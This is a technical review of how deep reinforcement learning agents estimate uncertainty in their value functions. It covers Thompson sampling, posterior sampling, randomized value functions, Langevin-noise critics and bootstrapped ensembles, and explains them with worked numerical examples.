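# Posterior sampling and Langevin dynamics for measuring uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning value functions

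## Why does an agent need to know how unsure its value estimates are?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a program called the agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Many of the best-known agents estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. Some of these estimates rest on thousands of trials and others are close to guesses, but an ordinary neural network outputs a single number in both cases. Researchers who study value uncertainty want a second number that measures how much data supports the estimate. One way to get it is to draw the network's weights at random from a probability distribution shaped by the data, which Langevin dynamics does by adding noise to ordinary training.

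### States, actions and Q-values

At each time step the environment is in a state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, $\pi$. Researchers usually assume that the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. A problem with this property is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

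Since an action can cost something now and pay off much later, the agent has to maximize the whole stream of future rewards, which it weights by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

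The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. If an agent had the Q-function of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$, it would have nothing left to learn: in every state it could take the action with the highest Q-value. This function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right].$$

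An action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state it leads to. If an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 20, then with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$.

The equation also gives a learning rule. After a single transition, the agent can compute the right-hand side from its current estimates and move $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the result, called the Bellman target. But the target is itself partly an estimate, so an error in the value of $s'$ spreads to $s$, and from there to every state that leads to $s$.

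### How a deep Q-network learns

For a small problem, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. A game screen has far too many possible states for that, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network took in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output one Q-value for each joystick action. It beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games.

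Training runs in a loop. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random one; Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. It stores each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer. Then it draws a small random batch from the buffer and takes a gradient step on the squared gap between prediction and target. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss in its now standard form:

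$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \right)^2\right].$$

The symbol $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained, and $\theta^-$ denotes an older copy of them, called the target network. Unlike the fixed labels in ordinary supervised learning, the labels in Q-learning depend on the weights, so each gradient step would also change the target. Using the older copy to compute the labels keeps the target fixed for a while. The replay buffer also helps because each transition is used in many updates, random sampling breaks the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and the training data changes gradually even when the policy changes suddenly.

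Taking the maximum over actions is easy when there are eighteen joystick positions. It is awkward when the action is a set of motor torques, because there is no list to run through. Actor-critic methods handle this with two networks. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates their Q-value; the actor takes a state and outputs an action. In the deterministic version that Hao and colleagues describe, the slope of the critic with respect to the action shows which way to nudge the action, and the chain rule passes that nudge back to the actor's weights $\phi$:

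$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \mu_\phi(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\phi(s)}\right],$$

where $\mu_\phi(s)$ is the actor's output and $J$ the expected return. The actor climbs whatever surface the critic provides. Where the critic is wrongly high, the actor climbs there as well.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a gambling machine pays 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, and somebody has played it a million times. A new machine has unknown odds, and somebody has played it once and it paid.

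The old machine's next payout is unpredictable, with a standard deviation of 0.5 that more plays will not reduce, but its average payout is known to within about 0.0005. If every payout probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the new machine's first play, then after its single win Bayes' rule gives an estimated average payout of two thirds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The new machine's next payout has a standard deviation of 0.47. The two machines' payouts therefore vary by almost the same amount, while the uncertainty about their averages differs by a factor of nearly 500.

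The randomness of the payouts is aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. Ignorance of the average payout is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. In cases like this one, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of plays. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that going from 10 coin tosses to 1,000 reduces it by a factor of 10, while the next 1,000 tosses reduce it by a factor of only 1.41. Epistemic uncertainty is what matters when an agent decides what to try next, because an agent that took varying payouts as a sign of ignorance would keep going back to the old machine forever.

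The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that it depends on how one describes the problem. With a sensor on the coin and enough data to learn the pattern, some of what looked like pure chance might become predictable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the usual definition with a case in which more data of the same sort never helps. A hidden bit fixes the outcome in situation 1, but all the data come from situation 0, where outcomes are coin flips unrelated to the bit. One observation of situation 1 would reveal the bit, but no number of observations of situation 0 will. This problem arises constantly in reinforcement learning because an agent's own choices determine its data, and playing the old machine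 teaches it nothing about the new one.

### Thompson sampling

The simplest setting for this problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent chooses among a fixed set of arms, each with an unknown chance of winning, and a pull has no consequences beyond its payout. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), arm A has won 600 times in 1,000 tries and arm B has won 2 times in 5.

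A greedy agent that estimates the value of arm A at 0.6 and arm B at 0.4 plays A from then on. B may well be the better arm, but the agent will never collect the evidence. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ plays B in 5 percent of rounds, and still does so after a million rounds, however bad B turns out to be. Murphy's worked table shows that this rule gives the action with the lower estimate the same 5 percent whether the two estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9.

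Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials, uses the posterior, which is the probability distribution over an unknown quantity after data have updated a prior. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the win rate of an arm with $w$ wins and $l$ losses is Beta$(w+1,\, l+1)$. A's posterior is narrow, centered at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.015, while B's is broad, centered around 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.17. In each round the agent draws one win rate from each distribution, plays the arm with the higher draw, and updates that arm's counts. It plays A if the draws are 0.61 for A and 0.35 for B, and it plays B if they are 0.59 and 0.70.

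B's draw is higher about 18 percent of the time, so the agent plays A with probability 0.82 and B with probability 0.18. These are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the better one, and they change with new evidence. The agent would play B about 4 percent of the time if B's record became 8 wins in 20 tries, and about 80 percent of the time if it became 14 wins in 20.

The agent draws a plausible win *rate*, not a plausible payout, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. If the agent simulated payouts instead, and the true win rates were 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it would draw a 1 for B and a 0 for A in about 16 percent of rounds (0.4 times 0.4), however long it had played, because more play does not reduce aleatoric noise.

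### Deep exploration and the DeepSea grid

An agent in a bandit problem can try any arm at any time, but in an MDP the informative state may be many steps away, behind states that give no reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the term deep exploration for methods in which the agent accounts for this by following a plan over many steps, giving up reward if necessary, to reach a state where it can learn something.

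The test case now widely known as DeepSea is a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right. It has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from cell to cell but stays fixed over time. Each move to the right along the diagonal carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and moves to the left carry none. The bottom right corner holds a chest, which the agent can open only by moving right $N$ times in a row. In the simplest version, the chest gives a reward of 1, for a total of 0.99 after the penalties.

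An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode. For $N = 50$, that is one success in about $1.13 \times 10^{15}$ episodes on average, which would take some 36 years at a million episodes per second. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent does even worse once it has learned that moving right carries a small penalty, because it then prefers to move left. Short-sighted curiosity also fails. Once the agent has found out which button means "right" in the first cell, it has nothing more to learn there, and moving right only brings the penalty.

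Thompson sampling can reach the chest. In the original version of the puzzle, the chest holds either a treasure or a bomb, with equal odds, and the agent draws one complete hypothesis from its posterior before each episode. Half the time the hypothesis includes a treasure, so the agent heads right for the whole episode and learns the correct button in at least one more cell of the diagonal. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues put the expected learning time at no more than $2N$ episodes, or 100 for $N = 50$. This works only if the agent keeps the same hypothesis for the full episode. If it drew a new one at every row, it would need fifty draws in a row that include a treasure, and the chance of that is again $2^{-50}$.

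That calculation assumes an exact posterior, which a deep network can only approximate. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) ran three agents on grids from size 10 to size 50, with 10,000 episodes each. At size 50, random play has about one chance in 110 billion of finding the reward even once in that many episodes. DQN and the actor-critic agent A2C failed to scale, but bootstrapped DQN, which trains several Q-networks and follows one at a time, kept learning up to the largest grid.

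Later results are more mixed. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on the size-50 grid for 500,000 steps, again 10,000 episodes, but removed the reward and counted how many cells each agent visited. Thompson sampling with an ensemble of actor-critics brought little benefit there over a standard actor-critic that explores only through random variation in its actions, though the same ensemble did well in a spiral maze. These results do not contradict the 2019 ones, because the 2019 test had a reward to find. They suggest that the quality of the approximation, and its fit to the task, matter considerably more than one would expect from the two-armed bandit.

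### Seeking uncertainty and avoiding it

Suppose a critic estimates the value of action A as 10, give or take 1, and of action B as 9, give or take 4, where the margins are epistemic. While the agent is learning and mistakes do little harm, B is more worth trying, because it might be worth 13, and if it isn't, the agent will soon find out. An optimistic agent adds the margin to each estimate and chooses B, since 13 is higher than 11. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each action from the agent's uncertainty and picks the highest, so it will often choose B too.

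Now suppose that the agent has to learn from a fixed set of hospital records, or that it steers a real vehicle. The same numbers then speak for A, and a cautious agent subtracts the margin and compares 9 with 5. Fixed data call for this caution because of the maximum in the Bellman target. Among many noisy estimates, the highest is often one that happens to be too high. An agent that can act will try the overrated action and correct the error, while an agent with only old records keeps the error and passes it back to earlier states. (A cautious operator may also want to refuse gambles whose odds are perfectly well known, but that is a matter of aleatoric risk.)

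Both uses need the margin of error, which for a bandit comes from counting wins and losses. A critic with many thousands of weights has no such count, and the targets it learns from are themselves uncertain estimates. Ensembles train several critics and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Distributional critics predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean, which captures the randomness of the environment and, on some accounts, part of the epistemic uncertainty too. Single-network methods try to get the spread of an ensemble from one network, for instance by feeding it a random index along with the state. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to each training step, so the weights keep moving among many settings that fit the data, and each setting can serve as a draw for Thompson sampling.

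## What would a posterior over Q-values be?

A posterior over a slot machine's win rate is easy to define, because every play is direct evidence about that rate. But an agent never observes a Q-value, which depends on future rewards under a policy it has not found yet. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) starts from the difficulty that an immediate reward is not a noisy measurement of an action's long-run value. One way around this is to define a posterior over models of the environment, which then implies a posterior over Q-values.

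### Drawing a whole environment

Suppose the agent knows which states and actions exist, but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as a random variable whose distribution expresses epistemic uncertainty. Each possible environment has exactly one optimal Q-function, so a distribution over environments determines a distribution over optimal Q-functions. To sample a Q-function, the agent samples an environment and computes its optimal Q-function.

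*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analysed an algorithm that does this, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Strens had introduced as a heuristic in 2000. Before each episode, the agent updates its distribution over environments using everything it has seen. It then draws one environment from the distribution, computes the optimal policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. In a small environment, the update is mostly a matter of counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. Combining these counts with a Dirichlet prior, the many-outcome version of the Beta distribution, gives a posterior over transition probabilities.

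PSRL does not make the best possible use of its posterior. A Bayes-optimal agent would also plan for how its beliefs will change with each future observation. Ma and Lee (2025) explain in *EUBRL* that this is usually intractable because the agent would have to plan over every combination of state and belief, and there are too many to list. PSRL only has to solve one ordinary environment per episode.

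The analysis rests on a simple fact. Given the history $H$ before an episode, the true environment $M^*$ and the sampled environment $M_k$ have the same distribution, so for any function $g$ that the history determines,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*) \mid H] = \mathbb{E}[g(M_k) \mid H].$$

On average, therefore, the optimal value the agent has just computed for the sampled environment equals the true environment's optimal value, which it can't see. Osband and colleagues use this equality to bound the regret. The equality holds only if the prior is right and the sample is drawn exactly from the posterior.

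A two-state example shows how uncertainty travels. In state A, "stop" pays 0.7 and ends the episode, while "continue" pays nothing and always leads to state B. In B, "left" pays 0.5 for certain and "right" pays 1 with an unknown probability $p$. Either choice ends the episode. The agent has gone from A to B ten thousand times, but it has pressed "right" only once, and won. With a uniform prior, the posterior for $p$ is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of two thirds and a standard deviation of 0.24. With a discount factor of 0.9,

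$$Q^*(A, \text{continue}) = 0.9 \,\max(0.5,\, p).$$

The agent knows the immediate reward of "continue" and where it leads, but not the value of "continue". With probability 0.25, $p$ is below 0.5 and the value is exactly 0.45. Otherwise the value lies between 0.45 and 0.9. The posterior has mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.15, and it is far from Gaussian, with a spike at 0.45 and a slope to the right of it.

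An agent that uses the average $p$ gets $0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.6$, which is less than 0.7, so it stops in every episode and never learns more. PSRL continues whenever it draws a $p$ above 0.78, which happens in 40 percent of episodes. For any such draw, "right" is also the best action in B, so the agent presses the button it is unsure about. The chance of continuing next time then falls to 13 percent after a loss or rises to 53 percent after a win.

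### Randomized least-squares value iteration

PSRL needs a model of the environment. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that model includes 4,000 distributions, each over 1,000 possible next states, and modeling the environment this way is infeasible when the states are game screens. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) proposed randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which draws Q-functions without a model. RLSVI adapts posterior sampling from linear regression, where exact draws are easy.

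Let the Q-value at step $h$ of an episode be a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta_h$. RLSVI works backwards from the last step. For every past transition at step $h$, it forms the target

$$y_i = r_i + \max_{a'} \tilde Q_{h+1}(s_i', a'),$$

where $\tilde Q_{h+1}$ is the Q-function it has already drawn for the following step. If $X$ holds the features of the past state-action pairs, one per row, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise variance of the targets, and the prior on the weights is a Gaussian centered at zero with variance $1/\lambda$, then Bayesian regression gives a Gaussian posterior with

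$$\Sigma_h = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\theta_h = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma_h X^\top y.$$

RLSVI samples $\tilde\theta_h$ from this Gaussian and uses it to compute the targets for step $h-1$. After RLSVI has worked back to the first step, the agent acts greedily on the sampled Q-functions for a whole episode.

In their 2017 paper on deep exploration, Osband and colleagues obtain the same regression draw without computing $\Sigma_h$. They add fresh Gaussian noise $z_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to each target, draw a random center $\hat\theta$ from the prior, and fit as usual:

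$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i + z_i - x_i\theta)^2 + \lambda \|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2.$$

The solution is linear in the Gaussian noise, so it is also Gaussian, and it has the posterior mean because the noise averages to zero. Its covariance is $\Sigma_h\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \lambda I\right)\Sigma_h$, where the noisy targets contribute the first term in the bracket and the random center contributes $\lambda I$. The bracket is the inverse of $\Sigma_h$, so the product is $\Sigma_h$, the posterior covariance. A neural network has no such formula for its posterior, but we can still train one on noisy targets.

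Suppose the agent in the two-state example has a table of Q-values, a nearly flat prior and $\sigma = 0.5$. After $n$ tries of an action, the noise in its value has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. "Right" has been tried once, so its drawn value is $1 + z$, where $z$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. "Continue" has been tried ten thousand times, so its own noise has a standard deviation of about 0.005. But the target for "continue" contains the *drawn* value of "right", so uncertainty about "right" also affects the value of "continue" at A, and the agent continues in about 67 percent of episodes.

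This is not the true posterior. Half of the drawn win rates are above 1, and the agent continues more often than the 40 percent that exact sampling gives. Osband and colleagues concede that RLSVI does not combine information as a coherent Bayesian method would. They also point out that the maximum makes the final Q-function non-Gaussian even though each regression step is Gaussian, and that the algorithm has to reuse the same noise when it makes repeated passes over the same data. With fresh noise, its estimate for "right" would be optimistic in one pass and pessimistic in the next, and the effects would partly cancel before they reached an earlier state.

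### The shortcut for neural networks

Deep-learning researchers often take a shorter route. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, set it out in an appendix as the justification for sampling critics with Langevin noise. They take a minibatch of $B$ transitions and compute a Bellman target $y_i$ for each. They then assume that the targets are noisy observations of the critic's output,

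$$y_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(Q_\theta(s_i,a_i),\, \sigma^2\right),$$

and that the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, and the negative logarithm of the product is

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(y_i - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

The sum is the usual squared Bellman error, and the penalty on large weights is weight decay. On this reading, training a critic with weight decay is a search for the peak of a posterior, and adding the right amount of noise to training would produce samples from the whole posterior.

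For a bandit, the argument is sound, up to the choice of noise and prior, because the target is the observed reward, which is a noisy measurement of the value being estimated. With delayed rewards, nearly every step of the argument has problems.

One problem is that the sum runs over a minibatch, whose size stays the same as the replay buffer grows. Taken literally, the distribution would be as wide after a million transitions as after a thousand. This is easy to fix by scaling the minibatch sum up to the size of the whole buffer, so that the distribution narrows as the buffer grows.

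### Targets that the network makes itself

The derivation treats the network's estimate for the next state as data. In the two-state example, suppose the estimates for state B are fixed while the agent fits the value of "continue". All ten thousand trips then give the same target. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a nearly flat prior, the regression posterior for "continue" has a standard deviation of 0.005. The correct standard deviation is 0.15, thirty times as large. The posterior is too narrow because the calculation treats each trip as new evidence, even though repeating the trip teaches the agent nothing about $p$.

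RLSVI uses the same Gaussian regression but avoids this, because each draw builds its targets from its own drawn values. It therefore matters a great deal whether an implementation trains each sampled critic on its own target or on a shared one. In the agent of Keswani and colleagues, all the critics regress on the same ensemble-averaged target, so the targets do not carry disagreement about the next state back to the earlier state.

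When the same weights appear on both sides of the error, the target is no longer fixed, and chance in the environment causes a different problem. Suppose an action leads with equal odds to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with no discounting. Its true value is 5, so even the true Q-function misses every target by 5. The squared error therefore favors Q-functions that give the two next states similar values, even when their true values differ. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs its likelihood to avoid this problem, known as the double-sample problem.

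Ho and colleagues go back to the Bellman equation and turn it around. In their undiscounted setting, they treat the observed reward as a noisy measurement of

$$Q_\theta(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')\right].$$

The agent observes rewards directly, and the formula relates an action's value to the values that come after it, so uncertainty can pass between them. Using the formula requires computing or approximating the expectation over next states, which again takes some knowledge of the environment. When rewards contain no randomness, the equations hold exactly and the posterior lies on a thin curved surface that is hard to sample. Ho and colleagues relax the equations with a little Gaussian noise, and show that the relaxed posterior can put substantial weight on policies that never reach the goal. The exact equations rule out circling forever with a small penalty per lap,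 because a value cannot equal itself minus the penalty. The relaxed equations only require the two sides to be close, so they can permit circling if the noise is large enough.

### Moving, correlated and biased errors

Every update of the target network changes all the $y_i$, and therefore the distribution the sampler is meant to draw from. If the sampler needs many steps to converge, that distribution may change before it does.

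One justification for the Gaussian error model is that a Q-value is a sum of many rewards, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, trace this argument to a 1998 paper by Dearden and co-authors. They reject it for the usual benchmarks because episodes end, most rewards in many tasks are zero, and the rewards along a path depend on one another. The Bellman error is also a difference between two Q-values that share nearly all their future rewards, so it need not be Gaussian even if both Q-values are. Dearden and co-authors assumed independence here, but acknowledged that it generally fails.

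Other researchers have looked for a better error distribution. *LLQL* (2023) derives a logistic distribution, assuming that the initial Q-estimates follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes maxima. *Symmetric Q-learning* (Omura, Osa and colleagues, 2024) starts from evidence that the errors are often lopsided and adds noise to the targets to make the errors symmetric, which sped up learning on simulated robot tasks. Van der Vaart and colleagues trained Q-learning agents to convergence on 19 small benchmark environments, ten times each, tested the remaining errors, and concluded that neither the normal nor the logistic distribution is statistically correct. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, their Bayesian agent performed best with a Gaussian width of 1.6, which clearly did not match the errors it was meant to describe.

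The shape of the error distribution may matter less than the correlation between errors. Least squares can find the right average under many kinds of noise, but the width of the posterior depends on the number of independent observations. Suppose 1,000 target errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all rely on the same few next-state estimates. Their average then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while the Gaussian formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.03.

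The upward bias from the maximum over actions can be large. If two actions are both worth 0, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages 0.56. With 18 joystick positions, it averages 1.8. The likelihood assumes that errors average to zero, so this excess counts as part of the preceding action's true value. Collecting more transitions into a poorly known state only narrows the posterior around the inflated value.

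A Gaussian prior over the weights is mostly a convenience, and few people could say what belief about Q-values it expresses. Van der Vaart and colleagues pooled the hidden-layer weights of Q-networks trained on 18 environments and found many more large weights than a Gaussian would predict. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better, and agents with a Laplace prior also performed better. The distribution of trained weights is only indirect evidence about what the prior should be, because those weights partly reflect the optimizer and the starting point.

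### A posterior over Bellman operators

Even if the shortcut does not give a posterior over Q-functions, Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argue in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that it gives a posterior over the output of the Bellman operator. This operator, $\mathcal{B}$, takes a Q-function and returns its one-step update, the expected reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. When the target network $Q_\omega$ is held fixed, each target $r + \gamma Q_\omega(s',a')$ is a noisy sample of $\mathcal{B}[Q_\omega](s,a)$ whose error averages to zero over the possible next states and actions. A regression on these targets therefore infers a posterior over the operator's output *for that particular $Q_\omega$*.

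This explains why the figure in the two-state example is so small. With the values for state B fixed, the one-step update for "continue" is known almost perfectly, and 0.005 is a fair measure of the uncertainty about it. It is a mistake to read that number as uncertainty about $Q^*$.

To recover Q-values, Fellows and colleagues average the operator over its posterior and look for weights $\omega$ at which $Q_\omega$ equals its own averaged update. They prove that, as data accumulates, the posterior concentrates on the true operator, or on the closest one the network can represent. The theory also gives a reason for using a target network. One set of weights learns the update quickly, while $\omega$, which represents the Q-values, follows slowly. If the regression inferred Q-values directly, as the earlier theory supposed, there would be no reason to keep a second, lagging copy.

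Fellows and colleagues tested an actor-critic version on two control tasks with sparse rewards: rocking a car up a hill and swinging a pole upright. It solved both in all five runs. Standard soft actor-critic never did, and a version tailored to be less pessimistic reached the goal in one run of five. A Bayesian variant that merged the two sets of weights failed on both tasks, which they take as confirmation of the theory. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because merging the weights removes the lag between them, which also destabilizes ordinary Q-learning. The merged variant might therefore have failed for reasons that have little to do with its posterior.

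### How variance travels through time

If a regression only captures the uncertainty of one step, something else has to add the steps up. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, do this with variances. For a fixed policy $\pi$, they define $u$ by

$$u_h(s,a) = \nu_h(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'|s')\; \mathbb{E}[P(s'|s,a)]\; u_{h+1}(s',a').$$

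The term $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which is the agent's uncertainty about the reward and the next state at this step. The rest is the expected uncertainty about later steps. This has the form of a Bellman equation with $\nu$ in place of the reward, so a network can learn $u$ much as it learns Q-values. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that $u$ is at least as large as the posterior variance of the policy's Q-values if mean rewards are bounded and no state recurs within an episode.

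In the two-state example, suppose the policy is to continue and then press "right". The variance of $p$ is 0.056 and discounting multiplies it by $0.9^2$, so the standard deviation for "continue" is 0.21, which is correct for this policy. The standard deviation for $Q^*$ is lower, at 0.15, because an agent that can press "left" instead loses less when $p$ is low. The theorem covers only fixed policies, not the maximum in $Q^*$.

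Many exploration methods add up standard deviations instead of variances, which can overstate the uncertainty of a sequence of rewards. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare a single uncertain reward with a chain of ten smaller ones that have the same total variance. The standard deviations along the chain sum to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the true uncertainty, so an agent that uses them as bonuses must try the chain ten times as often before the two bonuses are equal. In a simulation where the single reward was the better choice, averaged over 500 runs, the agent that added variances learned this quickly, while the agent that added standard deviations took much longer.

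On Atari, replacing the $\epsilon$-greedy rule in DQN with this method improved performance on 51 of 57 games. At each step, the agent adds separate noise to each action's value, scaled by $\sqrt{u}$. This scale accounts for uncertainty about the distant future, but unlike PSRL, the agent does not commit to one hypothesis about that future for the whole episode.

### Does the draw have to be exact?

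Exploration may not need an exact posterior. In the two-state example, RLSVI overestimates "right", continues too often, and loses some reward, but the agent soon presses the button again and the noise shrinks. An agent whose draws are too narrow may never press the button.

In their 2014 paper, Osband and colleagues make this precise with stochastic optimism. A random quantity $X$ is stochastically optimistic for $Y$ if $\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$ for every increasing convex function $u$, which roughly means that $X$ is higher, more spread out, or both. They prove that, when Q-values are stored in a table, the Q-values RLSVI draws are stochastically optimistic for the true ones. They derive their regret bound from this property, without showing that the draws come from the posterior. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) bounds the regret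 in every tabular environment with fixed-length episodes, rather than on average over a prior.

The 2014 proof requires noise with a standard deviation above $\sqrt{H^2+1}$ for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between $-1$ and 0. For 50 steps, that is slightly larger than the entire range of possible returns. The proof also relies on values being stored in a table, so it doesn't cover a neural network trained on shared or moving targets.

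Experiments with neural networks suggest that faithfulness to the *stated* posterior helps little. Van der Vaart and colleagues ran Bayesian Q-learning on simplified Atari games at several temperatures, where 1 is the posterior as written and 0 removes the sampling noise. Lower temperatures worked better, even in the game on which they had tuned the agent at temperature 1. On DeepSea, the grid with the hidden chest, an ensemble of noise-free fits also outperformed the posterior. These results could equally mean that exploration does not need Bayesian accuracy or that the posterior was badly specified. Ho and colleagues report that their method, which derives its likelihood from the Bellman equations, needed less data on variants of DeepSea than Bayesian methods based on Bellman errors. This is evidence that getting the posterior right helps, at least in problems small enough to allow it.

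The defence also applies only to exploration. A cautious agent that subtracts one standard deviation from each mean estimate would value "right" at $0.67 - 0.24 = 0.43$ under the exact posterior, but at $1 - 0.5 = 0.50$ under RLSVI's draws. With RLSVI, it would therefore turn down a guaranteed 0.45 to press a button it has tried once.

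## How do ensembles and single-network methods represent uncertainty?

Because exploration can work with approximate posterior samples, many researchers train an ensemble of Q-networks on the same experience instead of using an explicit posterior formula. The networks should learn similar values where they have plenty of data, but each extrapolates differently where data is scarce. Choosing actions with one network for a whole episode is therefore a rough form of Thompson sampling. How much the networks' disagreement reveals about epistemic uncertainty depends on what makes them differ and whether training preserves those differences.

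### Bootstrapped DQN

The bootstrap is a standard way to find out how much a result depends on the data somebody happened to collect. A statistician draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, repeats the calculation on each, and looks at how much the answers vary. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, carried the idea over to Q-learning. Their network processes the game screen in a shared trunk of convolutional layers and then splits into $K$ heads, each of which outputs its own full set of Q-values. The agent works as follows:

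1. Before each episode, it picks one head at random.
2. At every step until the episode ends, it takes the action with the highest value under that head.
3. It stores each transition with a mask, a row of $K$ random ones and zeros. Head $k$ trains on the transition only if the $k$-th entry is a one.
4. In training, each head computes its Bellman target from an older copy of itself.

Keeping the same head for the whole episode is essential. Osband and colleagues also trained two variants of the network, one that used a new head at every step and one that acted by majority vote among the heads. Both failed on long chains of states, for the same reason that redrawing the hypothesis at every row fails on DeepSea.

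On 49 Atari games, with ten heads and 200 million frames per game, bootstrapped DQN took less than 20 percent more computing time than DQN and reached human-level scores 30 percent faster on average, but its final performance was no better. Its best published scores were higher than those of double DQN, a variant of DQN with a less biased target, in 24 games, lower in 24 and equal in Pong.

On a measure of reward collected early in training, averaged over 14 games, bootstrapped DQN scored 0.62 and DQN scored 0.35. Better exploration may explain only a small part of this gap, because the 0.62 comes from a version in which all ten heads send full-strength gradients into the trunk, which in effect raises the trunk's learning rate. When Osband and colleagues divided those gradients by ten, bootstrapped DQN scored 0.41.

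Changing the share of the data that the masks gave each head had little effect on Atari performance. The final Bootstrapped DQN agent therefore trained every head on all the data and, despite its name, did no bootstrap resampling. The heads still learned distinct policies. Osband and colleagues suggest that this happened because the heads started from different random weights and their separate targets then amplified the small initial differences. They also warn that random starting weights will not be enough in every problem.

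### When every observed reward is zero

Resampling can only reproduce variation that is already in the data. If an agent has taken a thousand steps and every reward was zero, every resample also contains only zero rewards, and a Q-function that is zero everywhere fits them all perfectly. All the heads can converge to that function, even for states the agent has never visited, and the agent then has no incentive to visit those states.

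*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses eleven data points on a line to illustrate how ensembles represent uncertainty. Ten points have the value 0, and the one at the right-hand end has the value 5. Each bootstrapped network is trained on a random resample of the data. About 35 percent of resamples leave out the right-hand point, so the networks disagree widely to the right of the data. To the left, where the nearest points are all 0, their predictions all stay close to 0, however far from the data. Networks that differ only in their starting weights make almost identical predictions on both sides.

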